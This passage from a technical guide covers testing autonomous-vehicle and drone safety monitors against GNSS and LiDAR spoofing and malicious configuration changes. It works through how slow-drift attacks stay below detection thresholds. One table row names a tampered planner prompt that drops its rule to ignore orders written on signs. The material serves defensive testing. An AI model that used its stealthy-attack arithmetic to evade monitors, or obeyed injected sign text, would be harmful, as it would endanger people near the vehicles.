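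Bench tests should also include the wiring that sensors share. Interference on a shared power cable can reach every duplicate sensor at once, so a design that survives the loss of any one sensor may still fail.

### Timing on the device itself

On an edge device, the monitor often shares a processor, memory and power supply with the AI. A detection delay measured on a workstation, or on the device with nothing else running, is therefore likely to be shorter than the delay in actual use.

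The yard vehicle's detection delay is the time the residual takes to reach the threshold plus the time the monitor takes to process the readings and raise the alarm. The card allows 1.5 s for both. A threshold of 0.75 m would use all of that time, so suppose the designers choose 0.6 m, which the residual reaches after 1.2 s. If processing takes 0.1 s on an idle device, the alarm comes at 1.3 s. If the same software takes 0.4 s on a busy device, the alarm comes at 1.6 s, and with 0.5 s for the switch, braking starts at 2.1 s. By then the vehicle is 1.05 m off its path. Braking adds 0.5 m, so the vehicle stops 1.55 m off it and fails the 1.5 m criterion.

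Testers should therefore measure the delay on the target hardware under the worst conditions the vehicle may meet:

- **Full load.** Every model runs at once, on a scene with many objects, with normal logging switched on.
- **Heat.** Many processors slow down when hot to protect themselves. The device should run at the highest temperature in its specification until its own temperature stops rising.
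- **Low battery.** Power-saving modes can slow the processor or read sensors less often, and the supply voltage can dip when the motors draw a large current.
- **No network.** Software that waits for a reply from a server may hold up other tasks until it gives up.

Testers should also combine conditions such as heat, a low battery and a lost connection, because a device that copes with each one alone may not cope with all of them together. The attack itself can also add to the load. Zhang and colleagues list longer processing times in the perception software among the known effects of LiDAR spoofing. Timing tests that use an artificial load without an attack would miss this effect.

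The longest delay matters more than the average. If a slow response occurs once in 50 runs, a set of 30 runs has about a 55% chance of missing it (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). Testers can repeat bench runs thousands of times. They should start the attack at random moments, because a monitor that checks the residual every 0.2 s can respond up to 0.2 s later if the residual crosses the threshold just after a check.

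### LiDAR spoofing on real sensors

LiDAR spoofing is a good case for comparing the settings because researchers have tried it in simulation, on the bench and on moving vehicles. An attacker can inject points to create a false object or remove points to hide a real one.

Many early simulations assumed that an attacker could draw any chosen shape, such as the back of a car, in the scanner's data. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) checked this assumption in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, a study of nine commercial scanners. Of the seven on which they compared injection, only the VLP-16 allowed it, an older model that earlier researchers had used for almost all their experiments. Newer scanners fire their pulses at slightly random times (timing randomization) or give them a recognisable pattern (pulse fingerprinting). Manufacturers added these features to stop scanners from interfering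 with one another, but the features also obstruct attackers.

How much the scanner's defenses help depends on the rest of the system. Sato and colleagues put the measured effects into a computer model and tested one detector design trained on five datasets. With timing randomization, false objects fooled the version trained on Baidu's Apollo data in 10% of cases on average, down from 88%, but still fooled the version trained on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, in 100% of cases. A bench test of the scanner alone could not have revealed this difference.

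They then simulated a car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary one, with the Apollo driving software in control. When the removal attack began 18 m or more from the obstacle, the car crashed in all ten trials with each of three scanners, one of which had timing randomization. With a fingerprinting scanner, the XT32, it never crashed, even though the same attack had hidden the obstacle from the detector in up to 32% of cases. The tracking software probably kept track of the obstacle when the detector missed it.

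That zero applied only to the attack they had tried. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, adapted the removal attack to counter fingerprinting. On the XT32, it removed 96% of the points in the target area, compared with about 20% at most for the older attack. Outdoors, it hid a real car from the detector 98% of the time over 15 seconds. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) concludes from earlier research that none of these built-in features is enough to prevent a vehicle from missing pedestrians.

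*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) describes a newer chip design that assumes a stronger attacker, one who may know how the defence works but cannot predict the random values it uses for each pulse. Testers should give their attacker the same knowledge.

### LiDAR spoofing on moving vehicles

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues also tested the attack on a private road. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted scanner at 10 to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing 2 m beside the lane. Against a scanner with timing randomization, the older removal attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away, and driving faster did not weaken it. The braking distance at 60 km/h is also 20 m, excluding reaction time.

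The results for the adapted attack, on a different fingerprinting scanner, are harder to interpret. At 50 to 70 m, the detector always found the pedestrian without the attack and never with it. At 20 to 30 m and 60 km/h, the attack's reported success rate was 50%, but the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance without any attack, so the attack may have had no effect there.

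Tests with driving software in control of the vehicle ran at much lower speeds. In a control run, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car. Under the removal attack, at up to 5 km/h, it hit the mock car. In another test, at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a nonexistent wall. This vehicle carried an older scanner, so no run combined high speed, a new scanner and software in control of the brakes. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues think a crash at high speed is very likely. That is reasonable for software that relies mainly on its scanner, but a vehicle that also uses radar and cameras needs its own test. A follow-up paper, *From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), also covers detecting the attacks.

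Simulation can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, attacked vehicles that work out their position by matching laser scans. In simulation, at the most exposed places on the route, injecting a false wall caused larger errors than removing points on two of the three positioning algorithms. On a real vehicle, removal was worse on all three:

| Positioning algorithm | Error after removing points | Error after injecting points |
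|---|---|---|
| KISS-ICP | 8.4 m | 4.8 m |
| A-LOAM | 6.1 m | 4.1 m |
| hdl_localization | 4.2 m | 2.8 m |

The likely reason is that the simulated wall was complete, while the real equipment could place false points in only 8 to 10 of the scanner's 32 layers. A team that used the simulation to choose one attack for the field might have picked the weaker one. The figures are errors in the position estimated by scan matching alone, with no satellite or motion sensor to check the scanner against, so they don't measure how far a vehicle with several sensors would leave the road.

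The surroundings also affect the result. In the simulations, removing points shifted KISS-ICP's position estimate by less than 0.3 m on average where useful features surrounded the vehicle, but by 8.8 m where most of them lay in one direction. The yard vehicle might therefore pass the test between two rows of containers and fail it after a ship has taken them away. Choosing the attacker's position at random is also misleading, because it gave an average error of 1.1 m, compared with 14.1 m when Nagata and colleagues calculated the most damaging one. The later attack in *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) does not depend on the surroundings, although timing randomization or pulse signatures may limit it.

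Mirrors can create false measurements without any transmitter. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) placed mirrors near a car with a laser scanner. One arrangement made a traffic cone 4 m ahead disappear from the scanner's data. Another created a phantom object, which the driving software labelled as a car with up to 74% confidence. With the software in control, the test car stopped for the phantom. All these tests took place in clear, dry weather at no more than 8 km/h.

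To study a crash without staging one, the researchers fitted equations to their measurements and used them to add phantom points in CARLA, a driving simulator. The simulated car braked from over 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind hit it. This approach is sensible because the physical tests measure how large the effect is and a simulated crash endangers no one. But the crash depends on CARLA's own driving program, which replaced the real car's software, and on how quickly the simple model of the following driver reacts, and the road tests did not check either.

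### Safe and lawful conduct

A field test can endanger uninvolved people. Satellite navigation signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so even a small transmitter can mislead receivers far beyond the yard, including those on aircraft and emergency vehicles. Most countries prohibit transmitting on these frequencies without authorization. Testers should either use a cable or shielded chamber and check that no signal leaks out, or get permission from the radio regulator. The method on the scenario card transmits nothing, because it changes the position data after the data leaves the receiver.

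Laser tests can injure eyes. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues rented a road, kept other people off it and gave protective goggles to anyone the laser might reach. When software was in control, they tested only at night. Before publishing, they reported the weakness to companies that build automated cars with these scanners.

Every moving test also needs an independent stop outside the attacked path. On the yard vehicle, this could be a handheld button with its own radio link that cuts drive power and applies the brakes without using the planner, the monitor, the stored settings or any position data. If the test disturbs the vehicle's power supply, the stop needs a separate one. Before each session, testers should try the button with the attack running and the wheels off the ground, since the attack might interfere with the radio link. If the person holding the button takes 1 s to react, the vehicle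 covers 3 m before braking and 3 m while braking, so the clear area must extend at least 6 m beyond the vehicle's position when that person decides to stop it.

A test can leave the vehicle less safe than before if someone forgets to switch the monitor back on or leaves a shortened stop distance in place. Before the test, the team should save a signed copy of every file and setting. Afterwards they should restore that copy, restart the vehicle, read the values back from the running software and repeat the no-attack run. The software may still be using an old value from memory even when the file is correct. The team should also delete anything the vehicle learned during the attack. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack in which a single roadside flashlight corrupted the map a vehicle was building. An integrity check might accept such a map because the vehicle's own software wrote it.

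### What to log

The log has to show what the attack did, what each safeguard did and where the vehicle really was. For the yard vehicle, that means recording the injected offset as it reached the software, the raw sensor readings, the planner's output, the residual, the alarm, the switch, the brake command, the actual wheel speed and the time the alert appeared on the operator's screen. The true position must come from something the attack cannot affect, such as a fixed camera that films the vehicle against marks on the ground.

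Testers should also record the software version, settings, processor load and temperature, battery level, network state and weather for each run. Without these details, an alarm delayed by heat will look like a random failure. Logging on the device uses the same processor as the monitor and can delay the alarm, so a separate recorder is better where the wiring allows. A separate recorder also preserves the evidence if the device crashes.

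All of these records need a common clock. If the clocks on the attack equipment and the vehicle differ by 0.2 s, a true detection delay of 1.4 s can appear as 1.2 s or 1.6 s, and the longer figure would turn a pass into a failure. The clock should not depend on the satellite receiver during a spoofing test, because forged signals can change the time a receiver reports as well as its position. Testers can send an electrical pulse by wire to every recorder before the vehicle sets off and again after it stops, then use the pulses to line up the records and see whether any clock drifted during the run.

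## Tests with spoofed sensor data

A spoofing test checks whether the monitor detects false measurements in time. Large, sudden errors are fairly easy to detect, so a careful attacker changes the measurement slowly. Researchers have used both methods on real vehicles. The *RNL GPS Spoofing Retrospective* (2026) describes how the Radionavigation Laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin subtly steered a superyacht a mile off course and made an $80,000 drone plummet to the ground.

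### Predict, subtract, compare

To predict the yard vehicle's position, the monitor can add the distance the wheels have rolled to the last known position. With y for the sensor's reading and ŷ for the prediction, the residual is

r = y − ŷ,

and the monitor raises an alarm if |r| exceeds the threshold τ.

Suppose the yard vehicle's residual has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the monitor checks it once a second. If the noise is normally distributed and each check is independent, a threshold of 1.5 m gives a false alarm about once in 370 checks, or about every 6 minutes. A threshold of 2.5 m gives one about every 20 days. But the vehicle has only 2 m of free space beside its path, so it could leave that space before the residual reached 2.5 m.

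In practice, reflected satellite signals can shift the measured position in the same direction for several seconds. Testers should therefore treat the calculated figures as a first estimate and count false alarms during ordinary driving.

Noise is also a problem for the scenario card, which assumed a clean residual. To detect a drift of 0.5 m/s within 1.5 s, the card needed a threshold of 0.75 m or less. With 0.5 m of noise, a 0.75 m threshold would give about eight false alarms a minute. A 1.5 m threshold would detect the same drift only after 3 s, so the vehicle would fail the card. Averaging four independent readings per check would halve the noise and make 0.75 m workable, but satellite errors change slowly, so successive readings are not fully independent and the noise would fall by less than half.

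### How a slow drift escapes

Now suppose the attack moves the reported position sideways by 0.2 m/s. Ignoring noise, the outcome depends on where the prediction comes from.

Navigation software usually corrects its own estimate towards each new satellite reading, because an estimate from the wheels alone becomes less accurate with distance. The gain is the fraction of the residual that the software adds to its estimate at each check. With a gain of 0.2, the prediction moves a fifth of the way towards the false position every second. The residual stops growing when this correction matches the drift:

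0.2 × r = 0.2 m, so r = 0.2 / 0.2 = 1.0 m.

The residual never reaches 1.5 m, however long the attack lasts, because the monitor compares the false position with a prediction shifted by the same false positions. If the prediction comes from the wheel sensors alone, the residual grows by 0.2 m every second and passes 1.5 m after 7.5 s.

| Time since start | Error in reported position | Residual with gain 0.2 | Residual with wheels alone |
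|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.2 m | 0.20 m | 0.2 m |
| 5 s | 1.0 m | 0.67 m | 1.0 m |
| 10 s | 2.0 m | 0.89 m | 2.0 m (alarm) |
| 20 s | 4.0 m | 0.99 m | 4.0 m (alarm) |

After 10 s, the error is as large as the vehicle's free space, but the residual with gain 0.2 is less than two standard deviations of ordinary noise. Whether an alarm at 7.5 s is soon enough depends on how quickly the vehicle can stop.

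If the heading estimated from the wheels alone is off by 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, the predicted position drifts sideways by 3 cm/s, and the monitor raises a false alarm after 50 s. Designers can limit this drift by comparing movement over a fixed period, such as the last 20 s, so that the heading error adds at most 0.6 m to the residual. But a false drift slower than 0.075 m/s (1.5 m / 20 s) then stays below the threshold indefinitely. Testers should try several drift rates to find this limit, since a single rate might happen to be one the monitor detects.

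### Adding up small residuals

A threshold test judges each residual separately, so it ignores a small error that persists. A cumulative test adds the residuals up. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, use a common version called CUSUM (cumulative sum). It starts from S₀ = 0 and updates the sum at each check:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ).

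The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, then resets S to zero. The allowance δ must be larger than the average size of the residual in normal operation, so that S keeps falling back to zero. The yard vehicle's 0.5 m of noise produces an average |r| of about 0.4 m, so its designers might choose δ = 0.6 m and a limit of 2 m.

In the example with gain 0.2, the residual first exceeds 0.6 m at the fifth check. That check adds 0.07 m to the sum, the next adds 0.14 m, and the total exceeds 2 m after 13 s. The cumulative test therefore detects a drift that the threshold test would never detect. However, it takes longer than a threshold test using the wheels alone, and the reported position is wrong by 2.6 m when the cumulative test detects the drift. A better statistical test only partly compensates for a prediction that the attack can influence.

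In *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested a related idea on a simulated drone flying a square path. Their monitor predicts the drone's next state from a simple model of its motion, averages the prediction errors over a short window, and raises an alert when the average is more than 2.5 standard deviations above its normal level. When they added a slowly growing error to the drone's motion sensors, the monitor raised an alert after about 12 s, while a conventional residual detector took about 40 s. When they instead added short, irregular delays to the control loop, the monitor raised an alert after about 8 s. Such comparisons depend on how often each detector raises false alarms, because lowering the threshold makes almost any detector faster.

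Other researchers look for changes in the data over time. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that detectors for road vehicles should track how the residual evolves, because a gradual attack can look harmless at any single moment. GNSS (global navigation satellite system) is the general term for GPS and its equivalents. In *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, Panda and Guo (2025) look for a sudden change in values computed inside a drone's learned collision-avoidance software, and compare this method with a cumulative test.

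An attacker who knows the CUSUM test can hold the residual exactly at δ so that the sum never grows. But a genuine residual varies randomly, so a constant one is suspicious. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds randomness tests to the threshold and CUSUM tests. In its simulation of a ground vehicle, the randomness tests detected two attacks on the speed sensor. A third passed them but triggered the CUSUM test, which is a reason to run both. Longer windows reveal more hidden patterns but respond more slowly.

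### Cross-checks between sensors

In a cross-check, the monitor uses one sensor to predict what another should report. The check works only if the attacker cannot falsify both. The yard vehicle's wheel sensors and satellite receiver make a good pair because they measure movement in different ways, and a false satellite signal does not affect the wheels' rotation.

Sensors that look independent can share a weakness. For example, sound can disturb both accelerometers and gyroscopes. Xiao and colleagues conclude that combining sensors cannot fully protect a system from false measurements. Two sensors also stop being independent if their readings pass through the same compromised software.

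Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* that most small drones rely on GPS alone to follow a route, stay inside a permitted area and return home, which leaves a monitor little to compare. Even with two sensors, a disagreement shows only that one is wrong. The yard vehicle would need a third source, such as a camera that recognises markings on the ground, to tell which one to trust. The monitor does not have to identify which sensor is wrong if the vehicle only has to stop safely.

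### The test grid

The calculations above show that no single false measurement can test every monitor. Seven attacks cover the main cases:

| Attack | Example on the yard vehicle | Monitor it probes | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump | Position moves 2 m sideways between two checks | Threshold | An alarm at 1.5 m; none at 2.5 m |
| Slow drift | Position moves at 0.2 m/s for 20 s | Cumulative test, and whether the prediction is independent | With gain 0.2, only the cumulative test responds |
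| Frozen value | The last position repeats, once while driving and once while parked | Threshold while driving; a stuck-value check while parked | A parked vehicle's residual can look normal |
| Replay | Positions from an earlier lap return | Timestamp check, and comparison with the wheels | An alarm even when the two laps are similar |
| Added delay | Each position arrives 0.4 s late | Timestamp check | The position is 1.2 m behind, below the 1.5 m threshold |
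| Loss of signal | No position for 10 s, then a false one | Timeout, and the check on the first new reading | Missing data triggers a response |
| Two sensors falsified consistently | Satellite and wheel data show the same false movement | A third reference, such as ground markings | The satellite and wheel comparison stays silent |

In the jump test, the alarm may not last. With gain 0.2, the residual falls from 2.0 m at the first check to 1.6 m at the second and about 1.3 m at the third, because the prediction is moving towards the false position. An unlatched monitor would then clear the alarm while the position is still 2 m wrong. The log should show whether the alarm cleared because the position was correct again or because the prediction had moved towards the false position.

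A replay test can pass without revealing much if the vehicle repeats the recorded lap at the same speed. The replayed positions then match the wheels' motion, and the position error is small and does little harm. Testers should make the vehicle do something different halfway through, such as stop. If it stops, the replayed position keeps moving at 3 m/s while the wheels are still, so a cross-check should detect the attack within a second. A timestamp check should catch the replay even before the two laps differ, unless the attacker has also changed the timestamps.

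A monitor that looks only for large residuals may treat a lost signal as normal, because without a reading there is no residual. Cutting the signal during a test exposes this simple programming mistake. Testers should also try a false position when the signal returns. After a long gap, many navigation systems accept a larger correction because their own estimate has become less certain, so a false jump in position can be easier to hide.

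The cross-check between satellite and wheel data is expected to miss an attack that falsifies both. If nothing else raises an alarm, the vehicle has no protection against that attacker, and the designers must either add a third reference or show that nobody could falsify both sensors at once.

Testers can extend the grid with other types of attack. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* (2018) also covers rerouting, which swaps readings between sensors, and sign alternation, which reverses the sign of readings. To compare products, testers would need to agree on the grid's sizes and durations. Sharifi and colleagues found that there was no standard benchmark for testing small drones against radio jamming and that studies' methods differed too much for easy comparison.

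### How much harm an undetected attacker can do

Most evaluations report the share of attacks that a monitor detected. This measure works for a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who knows the monitor will choose one that it does not detect. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes two such attacks. A zero-alarm attack never pushes the monitor past its threshold. A hidden attack causes alarms only as often as false alarms normally occur. For example, if the yard vehicle's operators expect a false alarm every 6 minutes, they may see nothing unusual in an attack that triggers alarms at the same rate.

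Urbina and colleagues tested attack detection at a room-sized water treatment plant built for experiments. In one stage, a pump adds acid whenever the water's pH rises above 7.05. They falsified the pH reading so that the pump kept running, and both a threshold test and CUSUM detected the attack. In another attack, the pump stayed on after commands to switch off but reported that it was off, and only CUSUM detected this. CUSUM also detected all of several random attacks. Urbina and colleagues treat that perfect detection rate as a warning, because it is easy to create attacks that a monitor can detect.

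They therefore assumed an attacker who knows the physical model, the statistical test and the threshold, and who always stays undetected. The detection rate is then zero for every monitor, so they measured how much harm the attacker could do. Their graph plots the largest deviation an undetected attack can cause per unit of time against the average time between false alarms. Changing the threshold moves a monitor along its curve. One monitor is better than another if it allows less deviation for the same rate of false alarms.

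The measure is easy to calculate for the yard vehicle. An attacker can hold the residual just at the monitor's limit. With a gain of 0.2, the prediction then moves by a fifth of that residual each second, and the false position can move with it. With CUSUM, an attacker can sustain a residual of δ.

| Monitor, with gain 0.2 | Average time between false alarms | Fastest drift it never detects |
|---|---|---|
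| Threshold of 1.5 m | About 6 minutes | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 m/s |
| Threshold of 2.5 m | About 20 days | 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 m/s |
| CUSUM, δ = 0.6 m and limit 2 m | More than 10 minutes | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 m/s |

CUSUM is better than the 1.5 m threshold on both counts, assuming independent, normally distributed noise. However, it allows a single residual of up to 2.6 m when the sum starts at zero. Running the 2.5 m threshold alongside it lowers that limit to 2.5 m and adds only about one false alarm every 20 days. Basing the prediction on wheel data alone helps more, because the total false offset then cannot exceed the threshold by more than the error in that data.

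Urbina and colleagues applied the measure to a tank at the water plant. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so an attacker must hide a 0.3 m rise to cause an overflow. They ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. A threshold test could prevent an overflow only if it was sensitive enough to raise many false alarms. With CUSUM set to give a false alarm every 170 minutes on average, no undetected attack could make the tank overflow. The 170-minute average is rough because the run without attacks lasted only eight hours, or about three such intervals.

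Better predictions also gave the operators more time to respond. Water below pH 5 damages the plant's filters and pipes. With the most detailed of three models, an undetected attacker needed over 5 minutes to push the water below that level, compared with less than 3 minutes for the other two. None of the models could prevent this indefinitely.

Urbina and colleagues also used network recordings from a working US water facility with more than 100 controllers. CUSUM again limited undetected attackers more than a threshold test did. Predicting one signal using another that normally moves with it further reduced the deviation an attacker could cause, as long as the attacker could falsify only one of the two. The researchers recommend using real operating data to measure false alarms and simulation to measure harm, because nobody can run a full-strength attack on a working facility.

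The measure does not cover an attacker who controls all the sensors and actuators, who can keep the residual at zero while moving the plant into any state. The measure also treats deviation as harm, although a deviation of 0.3 m matters much more in a nearly full tank than in an empty one. *Estimating the Impact of Cyber-Attack Strategies for Stochastic Control Systems* instead calculates the probability that an important quantity leaves its safe range. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) applies similar reasoning during operation, and warns operators when a hidden attack would be likely to succeed, whether or not there is any sign of one.

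### Detecting spoofing from the way a drone moves

*Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes an experiment by Iyanuoluwa Alegbeleye and colleagues at East Texas A&M University. They used a public dataset of 96 real drone flights, 42 normal and 54 under controlled spoofing. Some attacks gave the drone a single false location, and others changed the false location over time. The team kept 22 whole flights for testing. This is better than splitting each flight between training and testing, which could let a model score well by recognising the flight.

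The eight models checked short sequences of flight data, without GPS, for unusual movement. Those already trained on large collections of other time-series data did best. One of them, Chronos, scored 97.5% with only 10 consecutive readings. This score combines the share of abnormal sequences it found with the share of its alerts that were correct.

That is a strong result on real flights, but it does not give the time between false alarms. If half the test sequences were abnormal and both shares were 97.5%, the model would have raised an alert on 2.5% of normal sequences. With one decision a second, that is a false alarm every 40 s, far more often than the yard vehicle's one every 6 minutes. Combining several decisions could reduce the rate but would also delay the alarm.

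The models' only input is the drone's movement, so they probably detect its reaction to the false position. If the false position drifted very slowly, that reaction might be too small to distinguish from an ordinary course correction. Recorded flights cannot be used to test whether such a drift would evade detection, because the attackers in them did not know about the detector and so could not adapt to it. The researchers next plan to run the checks during flight.

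### Moving a whole swarm together

Drones that fly in a group can check one another. Each drone measures its distance to the others by radio and compares it with the distance between their reported satellite positions. If an attacker moves one drone's reported position, as in the swarm searches of Yao and colleagues, the distances no longer match. If the attacker moves every reported position by the same amount c, however, they still do:

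(z₁ + c) − (z₂ + c) = z₁ − z₂.

The offset cancels out, so adding more drones or improving the distance measurements does not help. This is like falsifying two sensors consistently, but on a larger scale. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, Park and Yoo (2026) simulated the attack and scored several detectors on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. At drifts of 5 and 20 cm/s, two existing checks that compare drones with each other scored 0.48 to 0.49. A check against an absolute reference scored 1.0 at both speeds, but only 0.73 at 2 cm/s.

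The absolute reference, or anchor, is a position that does not depend on satellites. In the simulation, it comes from a camera that sees landmarks at known places on the ground. Only some of the drones need an anchor. The software reconstructs the shape of the swarm from the radio distances, then fits that shape to the positions of the anchored drones to find the true positions of the rest. One anchor is enough to detect a shift common to the whole swarm. Recovering every position requires at least three anchors that are not in a straight line, because otherwise the software cannot distinguish the formation from its mirror image.

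In 20 simulated runs with eight drones using real autopilot software, the attack moved the drones about 10.1 m without setting off any of the autopilots' built-in alarms. With four anchored drones, the method located the other four with a median error of 0.39 m. In five separate runs with simulated camera images, the median error was 7.1 cm after a satellite error of 3.2 m. That accuracy held only in an area about 4 m in radius where the camera could see enough landmarks.

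The attack can be detected from a single drone's data, even though the built-in alarms stayed silent. Park and Yoo also built a monitor that analyses the autopilot's residuals after the flight. It detected all 20 attack runs at each speed from 2 to 20 cm/s, but it also raised a false alarm in one of ten normal runs. The signal was therefore present in the data, and the built-in test was not sensitive enough to detect it. However, the monitor could not determine the swarm's true position, which matters for drones that have to fly home.

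An anchor has its own errors, which limit what it can detect. Suppose it drifts at rate γ in the same direction as an attack of rate v that starts at time tₛ in a test of length T. At the end, the residual is v(T − tₛ) − γT. The threshold has to be about γT, or the anchor's drift alone would trigger it. Detection therefore requires

v > 2γ / (1 − tₛ/T).

To be detected, an attack that starts a quarter of the way through must be about 2.7 times as fast as the anchor's drift. In the simulations, the slowest detectable drift closely matched this rule, with about 1.3 cm/s added by noise. By the same formula, the yard vehicle's wheel error of 3 cm/s would hide attacks slower than about 8 cm/s. Like the measure of Urbina and colleagues, this limit describes what an attacker can do at a fixed rate of false alarms. It applies only to steady drifts. An attack that started slowly and then accelerated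 took 33.4 s to detect, compared with 5.9 s for a steady one.

The method also depends on most anchors giving accurate positions. In simulation, the recovery error was 0.31 m when a quarter of the anchors gave false positions. It rose to 2.27 m when half did, because accurate anchors were no longer in the majority. A test of this defence should therefore attack the anchors as well as the satellite positions.

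A perfectly equal shift is also hard to produce outside a simulator. In *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026), Park and Yoo examine a more realistic attack with transmitters a few kilometres away. Real satellites are so distant that their signals reach the whole swarm as an almost flat wave. The wave from a nearby transmitter is curved, so drones at the edge receive it slightly later than drones in the centre. For a transmitter at distance d and a drone q metres from the centre, the extra distance is about

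q² / (2d).

With d = 5 km and q = 45 m, that is 20 cm. The attacker can delay the whole signal but cannot remove the curvature. In simulations with 16 drones in straight flight, a test for this curvature detected the attack in 13% to 60% of 10-second windows. When the formation turned and the drones had precise receivers, the test detected the attack in every window. An earlier countermeasure, which compares positions, detected the attack in at most 5% of windows.

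Injecting an identical offset into every drone's position data, as in the first set of simulations, would therefore remove the clue that the newer defence relies on. The defence would fail that test even if it could detect a real attack. A fair test has to simulate the signal timing at each drone or use real receivers in a shielded chamber.

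## Tests with malicious configuration changes

A malicious configuration change may take much longer than spoofing to cause harm. A false position starts to move the yard vehicle off its path at once, but a shortened stop distance has no effect until someone steps in front of the vehicle, perhaps weeks later. Testers therefore have to create the situation in which the setting matters, because almost any dangerous stop distance would pass a test on an ordinary lap.

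The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security gives the example of a pressure alarm whose threshold rises from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch (PSI). The gauge still reads correctly, and the alarm still sounds when an engineer presses its test button, so neither check reveals the change. A better test is to feed the controller a simulated reading of 200 PSI, which should trigger the alarm at the original threshold but not at the new one. A mechanical relief valve needs a separate test with real pressure, because it does not respond to simulated readings.

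### What an attacker can change

| Item | Example of a hostile change | What the test must include |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | A pressure alarm moves from 150 to 500 PSI | A reading between the two values |
| Speed or distance limit | The yard vehicle's stop distance falls from 5 m to 2 m | An obstacle ahead at full speed |
| Controller gain, which sets how strongly the vehicle corrects an error | The steering overcorrects and the vehicle weaves | A bump or a sharp turn |
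| Geofence, a stored boundary the vehicle must not cross | The permitted area grows to include a public road | A route across the original boundary |
| Prompt | The planner loses the rule that tells it to ignore orders on signs | A sign with an order on it |
| Model file | A replacement vision model misses people in yellow jackets | People in many kinds of clothing |
| The monitor's own settings | The residual threshold rises from 0.6 m to 3 m | A spoofed position |

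A weakened monitor is easy to overlook because the vehicle drives normally and the monitor raises fewer false alarms. With a threshold of 3 m, the scenario card's sideways drift of 0.5 m/s would trigger an alarm only after 6 s, but the vehicle leaves its free space after 4 s. Testers should therefore repeat the spoofing tests whenever the monitor's settings change.

*Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026) traces how commands pass through ArduPilot, a widely used open-source drone autopilot. A ground station can change the autopilot's controller gains, acceleration and tilt limits, noise filters and fail-safe thresholds by radio. The radio protocol, MAVLink, supports signed messages, but signing is optional and operators often leave it off. From their analysis of the code, Konapalli and colleagues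 conclude that raising the fail-safe thresholds can mask faults and let an attack continue for longer. They leave a fuller evaluation to future work.

They also question how ArduPilot recognises a crash. It declares one only if several conditions are all met for two seconds, including a lean of at least 15° and a horizontal speed below 10 m/s. A traditional fail-safe design assumes a fault unless certain conditions show that the system is healthy. ArduPilot's approach is easier to defeat, because an attacker can prevent the response by keeping just one condition from being met.

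### Four ways to install the same dangerous setting

Suppose the yard vehicle used to have a top speed of 2 m/s and a stop distance of 2 m. Its owner later raised them to 3 m/s and 5 m. An attacker has four ways to restore the 2 m distance while keeping the speed at 3 m/s, and each one tests a different safeguard.

| Case | How the 2 m setting gets in | Safeguard under test | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
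| Unsigned change | Someone edits the settings file on the vehicle | Signature check | The vehicle rejects the file and stays parked |
| Signed but harmful change | A contractor with a valid key signs a new file | Checks on the values | The vehicle rejects the file despite its signature |
| Old signed version | Someone reinstalls the settings file from the slower vehicle | Version counter | The vehicle rejects the file as out of date |
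| Change in memory | An intruder overwrites the value after the start-up check | Repeated checks during operation | The vehicle stops and raises an alert |

A vehicle that passes the test with the unsigned file may have no protection in the other three cases. Testers also need a control run with a properly signed, harmless change, such as a stop distance of 6 m, because otherwise a vehicle that rejects every update would get a perfect score.

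A check on the values might reject the old 2 m file even if the vehicle has no version counter, so testers should also try an old file whose values are still safe. Only a version counter would reject that file.

### Signatures, secure boot and attestation

The manufacturer signs a settings file by using a private key to compute a short code from the file's contents. The vehicle verifies the code with the matching public key, and verification fails if even one byte of the file has changed. This stops unsigned changes, but an old file still has a valid signature. To reject old files, designers put a version number in the signed part of the file and store the latest number in a protected hardware counter that can only increase.

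Secure boot applies signature checks to the software that starts the device. A small program built into the chip verifies the next program before running it, and each program then verifies the one after it. Settings are often outside this chain, so a vehicle can pass its secure boot test and still load an altered stop distance. The settings need their own signature check. The Canadian Centre also suggests encrypting model or configuration files for one specific device where feasible. For the yard vehicle, this would stop someone from installing a settings file copied from a slower model.

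Remote attestation lets a server check which files a device has loaded. A protected chip signs a list of the files' checksums together with a fresh random number from the server, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old report. The server then compares the list with the approved versions. The report covers the files only at the moment of measurement, so it misses later changes in memory. It also doesn't expose an old version that the server still lists as approved. Testers should cut the connection and record how long the vehicle keeps driving on its last approval.

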